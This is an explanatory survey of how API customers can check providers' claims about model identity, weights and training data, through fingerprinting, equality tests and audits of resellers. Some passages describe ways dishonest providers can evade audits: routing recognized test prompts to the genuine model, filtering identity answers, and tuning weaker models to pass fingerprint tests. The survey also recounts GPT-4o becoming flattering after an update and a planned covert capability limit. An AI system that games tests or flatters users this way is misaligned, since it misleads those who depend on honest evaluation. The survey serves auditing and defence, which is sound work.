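# Can customers technically verify what an AI provider claims about its models?

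## What do AI providers claim, and what can a customer see?

A business that builds on a large language model (a program that writes by predicting text piece by piece) usually rents access from a provider, the company that runs the model. The customer sends a prompt over the internet through the provider's application programming interface (API), receives an answer and pays by the length of both. Sometimes a reseller passes the requests on to the provider. The customer seldom handles the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but only the developer and its hosts have the weights of a closed model.

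The customer pays for a named model and receives text, but nothing in the text proves that the named model wrote it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, explain that large models are expensive to run, so a provider has a financial incentive to secretly serve a cheaper one under the advertised name. They call this model substitution.

### Three kinds of claim

A customer might want to check three quite different things, and evidence for one of them is rarely evidence for another.

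An identity claim is a claim about which model answered. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, includes a "model" field in every response. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, this field "reports the model that produced the returned message". Identity claims can also cover models run on other companies' machines. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Choosing a model* described models with the same date in their names as "identical across all platforms", which matters to anyone who buys Claude through a cloud host.

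A constancy claim is a claim that the weights have not changed since the customer last looked. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the company "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID", and that a new version gets a new ID. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* promises more, stating that a customer can lock in a version "so that performance and behavior remain consistent".

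Providers also make claims about training data. OpenAI states in its developer documentation that since March 1, 2023 it has not used data sent to its API to train or improve its models, unless the customer opts in. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* repeats the promise and lists what the company does train on: publicly available knowledge on the internet, data from partnerships, and material that its researchers provide or generate. A single misused file would break the promise about customer data, but the list of sources is so general that almost any training set would fit it. Both claims are largely separate from identity and constancy, since a provider could serve exactly the advertised weights for years and still have trained them on a customer's files.

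### From prompt to answer

In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a customer sends "Hello, Claude" to the model Claude Fable 5 and allows the system to fall back on another model if the request triggers a safety filter.

A reseller may change a customer's request before passing it to the provider. OpenRouter, a large reseller, removes certain settings that a provider does not support, so that requests still work when they fall back to other models. At the provider, a router chooses the model and the machine that runs it. The name in the request may be an alias for another model name. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, for example, gpt-5.6 is an alias for gpt-5.6-sol.

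The software then puts the system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the customer's words and splits all the text into tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. For example, "unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able".

A safety filter, which is a separate classifier, can then decline the request. In Anthropic's example, the filter declines it, so another model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the greeting, and the model field reads "claude-opus-4-8". For about an hour afterwards, later turns in the conversation may go straight to Opus. The model field still records this, but a customer who stores only the text won't know which model answered. The UK AI Security Institute's testing tool, Inspect, keeps this record automatically, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. OpenAI also runs filters during the answer. With its GPT-5.6 models, generation can stop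 for several seconds while a classifier reviews the output.

The model first uses its weights at this step, combining them with the tokens to compute a probability for every possible next token. Numerical precision determines how exactly it computes these probabilities. Quantization reduces precision by storing the weights, or the values computed from them, with fewer digits. For example, a common 8-bit scheme for values between −1 and 1 allows only multiples of 1/127, so a weight of 0.7372 is stored as 94/127, or about 0.7402. The error is small, and a model with 70 billion weights shrinks from 140 gigabytes at 16 bits to 70 at 8 bits.

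The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The draw is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, those probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always picks the more likely token.

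Even at temperature 0, the serving software and hardware can affect a model's output. Computers round as they add, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which pair the machine adds first. Serving software groups many customers' requests together, and the grouping can alter that order. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice.

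### Same weights, different behavior

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists much the same layers behind a model's name and adds retrieval, where the system looks up documents and puts them in the prompt. According to the paper, providers update these layers on separate schedules, often without changing the public name. Anthropic concedes this in the same document as its constancy claim. It says that the weights behind an ID stay fixed but that the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic can change, and it names such an update as the most likely cause when a stable model starts to behave differently.

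A change in a model's outputs does not refute a provider's claim that the weights are the same, nor do unchanged outputs on a few hundred prompts establish it.

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that it disclosed but did not intend users to see in operation. The safeguard applied to requests for help in developing frontier language models. Willison (2026) quotes the original paragraph from the system card, the safety document that accompanied the release, which said the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Rather than hand over to another model, Anthropic would limit Fable 5's effectiveness by modifying the prompt, by using steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal values to push its behavior in some direction), or by parameter-efficient fine-tuning (training only a small set of weights). *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits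 on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers protested within hours, and that the company apologized and said it would make the safeguard visible. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the revision on June 11, and requests of this kind now have their own refusal category in the documentation.

Under the original design, the model field would have read "claude-fable-5", which would have been true on any ordinary reading. It is less clear whether the weights would have been "the same", because a modified prompt leaves them unchanged, while fine-tuning of this sort changes a few or adds new ones. Casual testing would not have helped much either, because Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect only about 0.03% of traffic. A customer who sent 1,000 prompts typical of that traffic would have had roughly a one in four chance of triggering it at least once.

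A model's behavior can also differ between two customers on the same day. OpenAI lets approved cybersecurity customers switch on reduced refusals for GPT-6.2 Astra, while everyone else gets the standard safeguards under the same model name. A mismatch between two firms' answers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the provider made a false claim.

### Four levels of access

The tests a customer can run depend on what it can see. The lowest level of access is text only. Anthropic's published sample responses contain the text, the model's name, token counts and some status information. The name is worth recording, but the provider writes it, so it is part of the claim about the model's identity and can hardly be used to check that claim.

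At the next level, the provider also returns log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens. For example, a token with probability 0.8 has a natural log probability of about −0.22. A customer who sees only text needs a few thousand answers to distinguish a model that picks some word 80% of the time from one that picks it 78% of the time. With log probabilities, one answer from each model is enough to measure the difference, to within numerical noise.

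The leading closed models have largely stopped offering log probabilities. In a March 2025 table by Cai and colleagues, OpenAI returned them for the top 20 candidate tokens and Anthropic returned none. That table is now out of date, because OpenAI's current guide tells developers to remove log probabilities, along with temperature, from any GPT-6 request that uses reasoning. Customers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so with those two models they can use neither log probabilities nor temperature.

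Google also stopped providing log probabilities on its newer models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced them for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. A user later complained in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that they had stopped working from one day to the next. Another user, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* whether this was a bug, and was told on Google's forum that it was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return log probabilities. J_Kvt reported that they still worked on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. A checking method that needs log probabilities therefore works only while the provider chooses to supply them.

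A customer can check an API's answers against those of a reference copy, which is a trusted copy of the claimed model that the customer can run. This requires only hardware and effort for open-weight models, but only the developer and its hosts have copies of a closed model. The nearest substitute is to buy access directly from the developer and compare its answers with the reseller's, which means trusting the developer.

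The highest level is provider cooperation, where the provider produces evidence that outsiders cannot generate themselves. Much of this evidence relies on hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and in practice nobody can find two files with the same string. Under the standard function SHA-256, "hello" gives a string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives 185f8db3. Ristea and Mavroudis compare the situation with Git, the system programmers use to track versions of code. A model name on an API is more like a Git branch name, which moves to newer versions as the code changes, than a Git hash, which can only ever refer to one version.

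A provider can publish a hash of its model's weights as a commitment, a short value that binds it to those exact weights without revealing them. If the provider publishes the hash in January and an auditor computes the same hash from the weights file in June, the file contains the same weights. This does not show that the provider used those weights to answer any request. Showing that requires either attestation, which is a signed statement from protected hardware about what it has loaded, or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing anything about its secret inputs.

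### What a test result means

Without the provider's cooperation, a customer can only test the API's answers statistically. Cai and colleagues frame this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis, the assumption the test tries to reject, is that the provider is honest, meaning that for the kind of prompts being tested, the API's answers follow the same probability distribution as the claimed model's.

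The customer collects answers from the API and from a reference copy of the model, then measures how different the two sets are. Some difference will appear by chance, so the customer shuffles the answers between the sets, say 1,000 times, and measures again after each shuffle. If 12 of the shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 12/1,000, or 0.012. This is the probability of a difference at least this large if the provider is honest, though people often misread it as the probability that the provider is honest.

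A customer who raises the alarm whenever the p-value is at or below 0.05 accepts a false positive rate of about 5%. If the customer runs the test every day, the test would wrongly flag an honest provider about 18 times a year.

Some tests produce a score instead of a yes-or-no answer, and researchers often summarize their performance by the AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case the test should flag scores higher than a randomly chosen case it should not. Suppose a test for training data gives 0.9 and 0.4 to two texts that were in the training set, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two that were not. The training text scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. A test with a respectable AUC can still catch almost nothing when its false positive rate is kept low enough to support an accusation, so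 the AUC should be reported with the share of true cases the test catches at that rate.

### Bugs, savings and preparation

How useful a test result is also depends on the provider's intentions. The easiest case is an honest provider with a bug. In April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became oddly flattering after a training update that gave too much weight to users' immediate approval. As Ristea and Mavroudis recount, OpenAI reversed the change within four days, and the label "GPT-4o" stayed the same. Such a provider is not hiding anything, so even a crude test has a fair chance of detecting a big enough change.

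A provider or reseller that cuts costs is harder to catch. It may serve a smaller model or a quantized one, or send requests elsewhere when its machines are busy. It can also dilute the evidence. If it sends a share p of requests to the real model and the rest to a cheap one, the customer sees the mixture

P_mixed = p · P_claimed + (1 − p) · P_cheap,

and as p approaches 1 the difference sinks into the noise, along with most of the savings. Resellers can muddle things in less sinister ways too. APIYI describes on its own site three supply lines for GPT-6 Astra. The two official lines reject a temperature setting with an error, while the other accepts the setting and ignores it. A customer on that line who thought it had fixed the temperature for a test would be mistaken.

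The worst case is a provider that knows the tests and prepares for them. It can recognize benchmark questions, or the prompt "What model are you?", and send only those to the genuine model. It can also change the system and tune the new version until it matches the old one on the prompts a checker is likely to use. The customer's p-value is then valid only for the test prompts. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend that checkers disguise their prompts as ordinary use and spread them over different accounts, addresses and locations. They accept that no prompt-based method can catch a provider that has optimized against it.

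## Can a customer tell which model is answering?

Customers of a closed model have no copy of it to compare against, so they have to identify the model from its answers. Researchers call a recognizable pattern in a model's outputs a behavioral fingerprint. Fingerprints work well for telling unrelated models apart but poorly for closely related ones, and every method needs answers known to come from the claimed model for comparison. For a closed model, those answers come from the developer's own API, so customers can use these methods to check a reseller but not the developer itself.

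### Asking the model its name

Customers can ask a model what it is, but in tests by Cai and colleagues, the answers gave at best the model's family and developer. The researchers put identity questions 500 times each to four open-weight models (Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 72B), in both full-precision and 8-bit versions. The models correctly answered questions about their number of weights or precision less than 5% of the time, and often refused or made up a figure. A reseller that swapped a large Llama for a small one would pass this test, since both call themselves Llama.

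The reseller can also use a system prompt to dictate how a model identifies itself. Cai and colleagues gave Gemma, Mistral and Qwen a system prompt stating that they were LLaMA, from Meta AI. The models' answers mostly matched the prompt, but there were occasional exceptions, such as a reply that Mistral AI had trained the model, "not Meta AI".

Even when a reseller is honest, the model it serves can misidentify itself. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) lists 14 models that gave a wrong name or maker without being told to. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini called itself GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named Google's DeepMind as its maker. This usually happens because developers train models on text generated by other models, most often OpenAI's. Only one model in the study, an early Mistral 7B, correctly gave its exact version.

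Fingerprinting identifies a model by answers that it gives reliably and other models don't, whether or not those answers are true. For example, Phi-3-mini identifies itself as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly identifies itself as Phi, so the false answer distinguishes the two.

### Eight questions

LLMmap, a tool built by Pasquini and colleagues, is named after Nmap, a scanner that security testers use to identify a remote computer's operating system. Nmap sends unusual network messages and examines how the computer responds. LLMmap identifies a model in much the same way, by sending it questions and examining its answers.

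A good question for identifying a model draws different answers from different models, and similar answers from the same model whatever its system prompt or temperature. The researchers collected about 50 candidates. Some were about the model itself, such as when its training data ended. Some were harmful requests, included because each model tends to refuse in its own words. Others were questions like "Is racism wrong?" or sentences that mixed several languages. A search program then picked eight that worked well together.

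Next, the researchers asked 42 model versions, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the eight questions. Each version answered under 75 setups, which varied the system prompt and sampling settings and sometimes added retrieved documents or an instruction to reason step by step. The researchers used an embedding model to convert every question and answer into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. They then trained a small neural network to identify the model version from all eight question-answer pairs together.

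The researchers tested this network on system prompts and settings that were not in its training data. It identified the right version 95.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random guessing. Three questions were enough to reach 90% accuracy. The worst result was about 85%, for Meta's Llama 3 70B, mainly because the network confused it with Smaug, which another company made by training Llama 3 70B a little further.

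A network trained to identify 42 models will always name one of them, even when the true model is not among them. LLMmap therefore has a second mode, which turns the eight answers into a signature of 384 numbers and finds the nearest signature in a database. Adding a model to the database requires its answers but no retraining. In this mode, LLMmap correctly identified 91% of the models it had trained on but only 81.2% of models added later. The lower figure matters more to a customer, since the model being checked will usually be newer than the tool. At that accuracy, an honest reseller would fail roughly one run in five, so a single mismatch is weak evidence that a reseller has substituted a different model.

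### Writing style

A customer can also try to identify a model by the style of its ordinary answers, without special questions. The customer collects many texts from each model and trains a classifier to predict which model wrote a given text. Cai and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues in which such classifiers told different models apart about 98% of the time. Accuracy was around 80% for larger and smaller models of the same family.

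Classifiers trained on output text failed to distinguish models from their quantized versions. Cai and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier to tell each of four models from each of its two 8-bit versions, using 10,000 texts per version. The 32 accuracies ranged from 48.7% to 51.65%. With 2,000 test texts per comparison, guessing would usually score within about two points of 50%, so there is no sign that the classifiers learned anything.

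Benchmark scores don't help much either. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% at full precision and 77.8% in 8-bit form. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the 8-bit version did better. Scores dropped more for the smallest models, with Llama 3 8B falling from 20.4% to 15.2% on a set of competition mathematics problems. But a customer who saw such a drop couldn't be sure of the cause, because a high temperature also lowers scores and a provider doesn't have to disclose the temperature it uses.

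### An audit of unofficial resellers

All of these results come from laboratories, where the researchers knew which model was answering. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at CISPA, a German research center for information security, used LLMmap to test real sellers. Their paper, *Real Money, Fake Models*, studies what they call shadow APIs, which are services that resell closed models using their own credentials, don't document where they send requests, and get around the developers' regional restrictions.

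The team started with 2,113 papers with public code from two large AI conferences in 2024. The code for 92 of them called a language model through an API, and 21 of those used a shadow API. The team then searched GitHub for the shadow APIs' web addresses and found more papers and services, bringing the total to 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of them accepted at peer-reviewed venues. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Four had shut down by the time the team wrote up its results.

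Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues audited three of the services (labeled A, E and H) in depth, testing eight models on each, for a total of 24 endpoints. On 11 of the 24 (45.83%), the fingerprint matched a different model from the one offered. Another three (12.50%) matched the right model, but their distance from its signature was more than 1.25 times that of the official API.

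| Model on sale | Nearest fingerprint | Service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | A, E |
| GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B | H |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | A |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | H |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | A, E |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A, H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | A |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B | H |

To measure the test's error rate, the team set up six endpoints of its own, three honest and three with a swapped model. LLMmap classified them correctly 96% of the time. It wrongly flagged an honest endpoint in 3% of runs and missed a swap in 5%. At that false positive rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false alarm, not 11. An equality test, a statistical comparison explained in the next section, broadly agreed with the fingerprints.

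So something was wrong with many of these endpoints, but it is less clear what. Some of the mismatches look like cost-cutting, such as a small open-weight Qwen model in place of GPT-4o mini. But a seller trying to save money has no obvious reason to serve GPT-5 to customers who paid for GPT-5 mini, or GPT-4o to those who paid for GPT-4o mini. LLMmap is known to confuse closely related models, and the team's own honest endpoints did not include either of the mini models, so the 3% figure may not apply to those two.

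For GPT-5 on services A and E, the nearest fingerprint belonged to GLM-4-9B, an open-weight model with nine billion weights. Yet on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5, far closer than one would expect of so small a model. LLMmap reports the nearest signature in its database however distant it is, and here it was distant. The services may have used a third model that the database lacked, or changed GPT-5's behavior in some other way. According to the paper, a match "supports but does not prove" which model is running. The paper's term "deceptive model claim" means a mismatch between the name on sale and the fingerprint, and doesn't establish what the operator intended.

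It should worry customers more that all three services' endpoints for Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint check but scored far below the official model. The match on service A was a loose one. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the official model answered 83.82% correctly, while the three services averaged 36.95%. On a legal reasoning test, the services scored 40 to 43 points lower than the official model.

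Zhang and colleagues guess, but didn't test, that the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. The scores of all three services fell to almost exactly the same level, which suggests a shared cause, such as a common supplier or setting, but the researchers couldn't identify one.

Across the 24 endpoints, price relative to the official price did not predict how much accuracy fell, although 24 is a small sample for ruling out a relationship.

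The 45.83% figure describes these three services during those few months. The paper does not extend it to the other 14 services it identified, and it excludes official APIs, documented channels such as Microsoft's Azure, and resellers that disclose their routing, such as OpenRouter. The figure therefore does not measure how often OpenAI or Google swap models on their own customers.

### When only some requests go elsewhere

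Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of fingerprint in a second audit, *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. They tested ten commercial gateways, which resell several developers' models through one API. They set 55 problems in mathematics, science, geography and recent events, and asked for each answer in a fixed format with the reasoning steps listed. They avoided asking models to identify themselves because a system prompt can easily fake the answers. Their classifiers used the correctness of each answer and the number, length and formatting of its reasoning steps.

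Each model answered every problem five times, giving 275 responses per model. On OpenAI's API, the classifier recognized 97% of GPT-5's responses as GPT-5. Across the gateways, that share ranged from 13% to 97%. For Claude Sonnet 4, it ranged from 58% to 97%.

One gateway scored 48% on GPT-5. It may have sent about half of its requests to GPT-5 and the rest to a cheaper model. Or it may have sent every request to GPT-5 with a changed prompt or a tight length limit, so that each answer only half resembled GPT-5's usual output. Lin and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in 25-turn conversations with GPT-4o through the same gateway. At the 24th turn, the official API could still reproduce two early facts in all five conversations, but the gateway could in only one. Either a weaker model was answering or the gateway was quietly dropping the start of the conversation. Both harm the customer,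 but only the first is model substitution. Bills were easier to check, and one gateway charged 62.8% more for GPT-4o than its published prices implied. Lin and colleagues describe these results as a snapshot, not a lasting ranking of the gateways.

If a provider substitutes another model for only some requests, a test has to find a few foreign answers among many genuine ones. Very short answers suit this because a customer can collect many of them cheaply. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) fingerprints models from the distribution of their single-token outputs. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a test that uses requests for random numbers and short random strings. These requests have no correct answer for a model to have memorized, and language models are poor at producing random output, with each model overusing its own set of digits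 and patterns.

IRIS first collects random strings from a trusted source of the claimed model and from likely substitutes. It trains a classifier on them, which gives every string a score for how untypical it is of the claimed model. The checker sets a threshold on this score, and a string above the threshold counts as a "tell". The checker can then work out how many queries it needs before sending any to the suspect reseller:

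m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

Here m is the number of queries and ln is the natural logarithm. ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute (1 − p in the previous section's mixture formula). q is the probability that an answer from the substitute is a tell. δ is the risk the checker accepts of seeing no tell while the substitution is happening.

A query produces a tell with probability at least εq, since the query has to reach the substitute and its response has to contain a tell. The probability that m independent queries produce no tell is at most (1 − εq)^m, which is at most e^(−εqm). Setting this last bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

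Suppose a reseller diverts one request in ten (ε = 0.1), 42% of the substitute's answers are tells (q = 0.42), and the checker accepts a 5% risk of missing the substitution (δ = 0.05). Then ln(1/δ) is about 3.00 and εq is 0.042. Dividing the first by the second gives 71.3, so the checker needs 72 queries. The checker would need eight queries if the reseller diverted every request, and 714 if it diverted one in a hundred.

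These numbers cover only the risk of missing a substitution. The genuine model will sometimes produce a tell too. If it does so with probability α₁, the chance of a false alarm over m queries is at most mα₁. To keep that chance below 5% over 72 queries, α₁ must be no more than about 0.0007, or one answer in 1,440. Confirming a rate that low takes about 4,300 answers from the trusted source with no tells. Most of the work is therefore done before the audit starts, but the checker can reuse it for many resellers.

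Some pairs of models have no such clean threshold because their random strings overlap too much. The number of queries needed then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so detecting one diverted request in a hundred takes a hundred times as many queries as detecting one in ten, rather than ten times as many.

Zhang and colleagues tried IRIS on 17 models available through OpenRouter. They mixed real answers from pairs of models to simulate a reseller that diverts 30% of its requests, and ran a version of the test that counts tells over 80 queries. For the 218 of 272 possible pairs in which the two models were distinct enough, the test detected the mixture 85% of the time on average and wrongly flagged 1.7% of honest streams. When the substitute was a model that IRIS had no examples of, the detection rate fell only to 78%. The other 54 pairs were too hard to tell apart. Many were close relatives,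 such as two models of the Qwen3 family, and a reseller trying to cut costs would be tempted to substitute a cheaper model from the same family.

IRIS can also be too sensitive for its purpose. When the team used it to compare providers of the same open-weight model through OpenRouter, 14 of the 15 pairs of providers were distinguishable. The team attributes this to quantization and to differences in the low-level code that does the arithmetic. So quantization may well show up in random strings, even though a style classifier found no trace of it in ordinary prose. But a provider that uses different arithmetic code hasn't broken a promise, and a customer who sees only that two providers differ can't tell which of the two causes is responsible.

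### Tests that a seller can recognize

The formula for m holds only if the reseller treats test queries like any others. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest reseller can match incoming prompts against known test questions and send only the matches to the genuine model. ε is then zero on the test queries, however large it is on the queries the customer cares about, so no value of m will reveal the substitution.

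Answering test queries with the advertised model costs the provider almost nothing. LLMmap's standard test uses eight queries, while a customer may send the same reseller thousands of requests a day. Such tests are also easy to recognize, because LLMmap's queries are public and few ordinary customers ask for 80 random strings in a row. A provider that doesn't want to check for known test prompts can instead divert less traffic to a substitute model whenever it sees the same prompt repeatedly.

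Pasquini and colleagues tried a cruder defense, a filter that replaced any answer naming a model or containing a refusal. It cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. They recovered most of the lost accuracy by switching to other kinds of questions, but a provider could learn to filter those too. Zhang and colleagues note in the IRIS paper that researchers have also tuned weaker models to pass published fingerprint tests.

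Pasquini and colleagues trained LLMmap on answers to 30 prompts drawn at random from a public collection of 52,000 everyday tasks, such as rewriting a sentence or listing synonyms, so that test queries would pass for ordinary work. LLMmap reached 90% accuracy with these prompts, the same level it had reached with three specialized questions. A customer can draw a new set for every audit, so that the provider has no fixed list to match against, and can scatter the prompts among real requests. Each new set adds to the cost of the audit because it requires fresh answers from the developer's API and a newly trained classifier.

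## Can a customer check an open-weight model against its own copy?

A fingerprint shows which of several known models an answer resembles most. A customer who pays a provider to run an open-weight model can do a narrower test of whether the provider's answers match the published weights. The customer runs a reference copy on its own or rented machines, then either compares a large set of answers from each source statistically or checks the provider's answers token by token. The token-by-token check is much more sensitive, but it works fully only if the provider lets the customer fix the randomness in sampling.

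### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe a test that needs only text from the provider. The customer sends the same prompts to the provider and to the reference copy, several times each, and measures the distance between the two sets of answers. The distance is called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = K(reference, reference) + K(provider, provider) − 2 · K(reference, provider)

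Each K is the average similarity between two answers to the same prompt, drawn from the sets in brackets. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal, so the MMD is close to zero.

Gao and colleagues measure similarity with a function called a kernel. They use a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two answers have the same token. Suppose the reference copy answers a prompt with "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the provider answers with "the dog sat" and "the dog ran". The two reference answers agree in two positions, as do the provider's two answers. The four mixed pairs agree in 2, 1, 1 and 2 positions, an average of 1.5. The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1.

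The customer can check whether a distance of 1 is large by using the shuffling procedure from the first section, known as a permutation test. There are three ways to split these four answers into two pairs. Two of them give an MMD of 1 and the third gives −2, so the p-value is 2/3. Four answers are too few to show that the models differ, even though both of the provider's answers mention a dog.

The Hamming kernel takes little compute and works with fairly few answers, but it compares one position at a time, so it misses differences that appear only in how words are combined. For example, the MMD is zero between a model that answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability and one that answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability.

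Gao and colleagues first tried the test on altered versions of five Llama and Mistral models. Some were quantized, and others carried a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. The team collected ten answers of up to 50 tokens to each of 25 prompts from Wikipedia in five languages. At a false positive rate of 5%, the test's median power (the probability that it catches a real difference) was 77.4%.

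That figure applies when the customer can compare tokens. Many APIs return only finished text, so the customer has to compare characters, which makes the test less likely to detect a change. For Llama 3.1 8B, the character version still detected 4-bit quantization every time, but detected 8-bit quantization only 7% of the time, barely more often than it would flag an honest provider. It detected substitution of Llama 3.1 70B for the 8B model 75% of the time, and substitution of models from other families every time.

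In summer 2024 the team audited 31 endpoints at nine companies, covering four Llama models. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those produced by Meta's weights at both full and 16-bit precision. Eleven failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together. Each audit cost $1 or less.

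A failed test means the text follows a different distribution, which can happen even if the provider hasn't substituted a cheaper model. The output of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from that of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. But Perplexity's sample answers were unusually similar to one another, as one would expect if it had served the right weights at a lower temperature than the team requested.

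### One answer per prompt

A provider can easily spot a test that sends each prompt ten times. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a test in which the customer sends the provider 100 ordinary prompts once each and generates 100 answers to each prompt on the reference copy.

The customer then scores every answer by how predictable its tokens are under the reference copy. At each position, the copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the answer's score is the average natural logarithm of its tokens' ranks. An answer whose four tokens rank 1, 1, 3 and 1 scores (ln 3)/4, or about 0.27. The customer compares the provider's score with those of the 100 local answers. If 62 local answers score lower and four tie with it, the customer picks its position at random between 0.62 and 0.66.

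If the provider serves the claimed model, its answer is just another draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The customer sorts the positions from all n prompts as r₁ to rₙ and compares them with evenly spaced points, using the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

A large ω² means that the positions bunch together. They bunch near 1, for example, when the provider's model repeatedly outputs tokens to which the reference copy assigns a low probability.

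Zhu and colleagues compared this test with the MMD test, running each on 100 API answers of up to 30 tokens. The table shows each test's power, averaged as the share of diverted requests ranges from none to all.

| Substitute | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
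| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

A test that flagged 5% of providers at random would score 0.05, so both tests are of little use for detecting 8-bit versions of Gemma or Mistral. Both were better at detecting hidden system prompts designed to remove a model's safety training, for which the rank test averaged 0.86 or more.

The rank test is also less sensitive to formatting. When the team tested Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, the MMD test flagged it every time, while the rank test flagged it only 19% of the time. The service was dropping the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. Once the team put the space back, the MMD test flagged the model only 21% of the time.

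### Diverted traffic and honest differences

Both tests weaken when a provider diverts only some requests, because most answers still come from the genuine model. Cai and colleagues conclude that statistical tests on output text need many queries and still miss subtle substitutions.

A test can also wrongly flag an honest provider. Providers choose their own default temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts, often without documenting them. According to *AgentProv* (2026), a system prompt added by the provider can change the text enough for a test to report a substitution that never happened. A customer can avoid these false alarms by raising the test's threshold, but will then miss more real substitutions.

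TokenRhythm Technologies (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tries to separate the two effects. A provider's settings change all of its answers a little, whereas partial substitution adds a few answers that are very unusual for the claimed model. The customer feeds each answer to the reference copy and computes its surprisal, the negative log probability of its tokens. The answer's score is

z = (actual surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

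If the copy's own answers have an expected surprisal of 20 and a standard deviation of 4, an answer with a surprisal of 34 scores 3.5.

The expected value depends on the temperature, which the customer may not know. API-TAIL therefore tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the scores add up to nearly zero. This removes most of the effect of the provider's settings. API-TAIL then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the threshold for this count, the customer runs the reference copy under 16 to 19 plausible configurations. For each configuration, the customer finds the count that only 5% of honest audits exceed, then uses the largest of these counts as the threshold.

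TokenRhythm tested the method on 26 endpoints that it judged honest from their documentation and a short probe, all serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. With 200 requests per audit, no endpoint had a false positive rate above 6.9%. To test whether the method could detect substitution, the team replaced some answers with real ones from other models. When 10% of answers were replaced, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and required two to eight minutes of computing on one graphics processor (GPU).

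API-TAIL performed poorly in one of the other three settings, where the substitute was the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, accessed through its developer's own platform with default settings. It never detected 10% substitution and detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time. When the same release came from another provider, it detected 10% substitution 69% of the time. The poor result is a concern because a provider might keep running an older model of the same size and family to avoid the work of upgrading.

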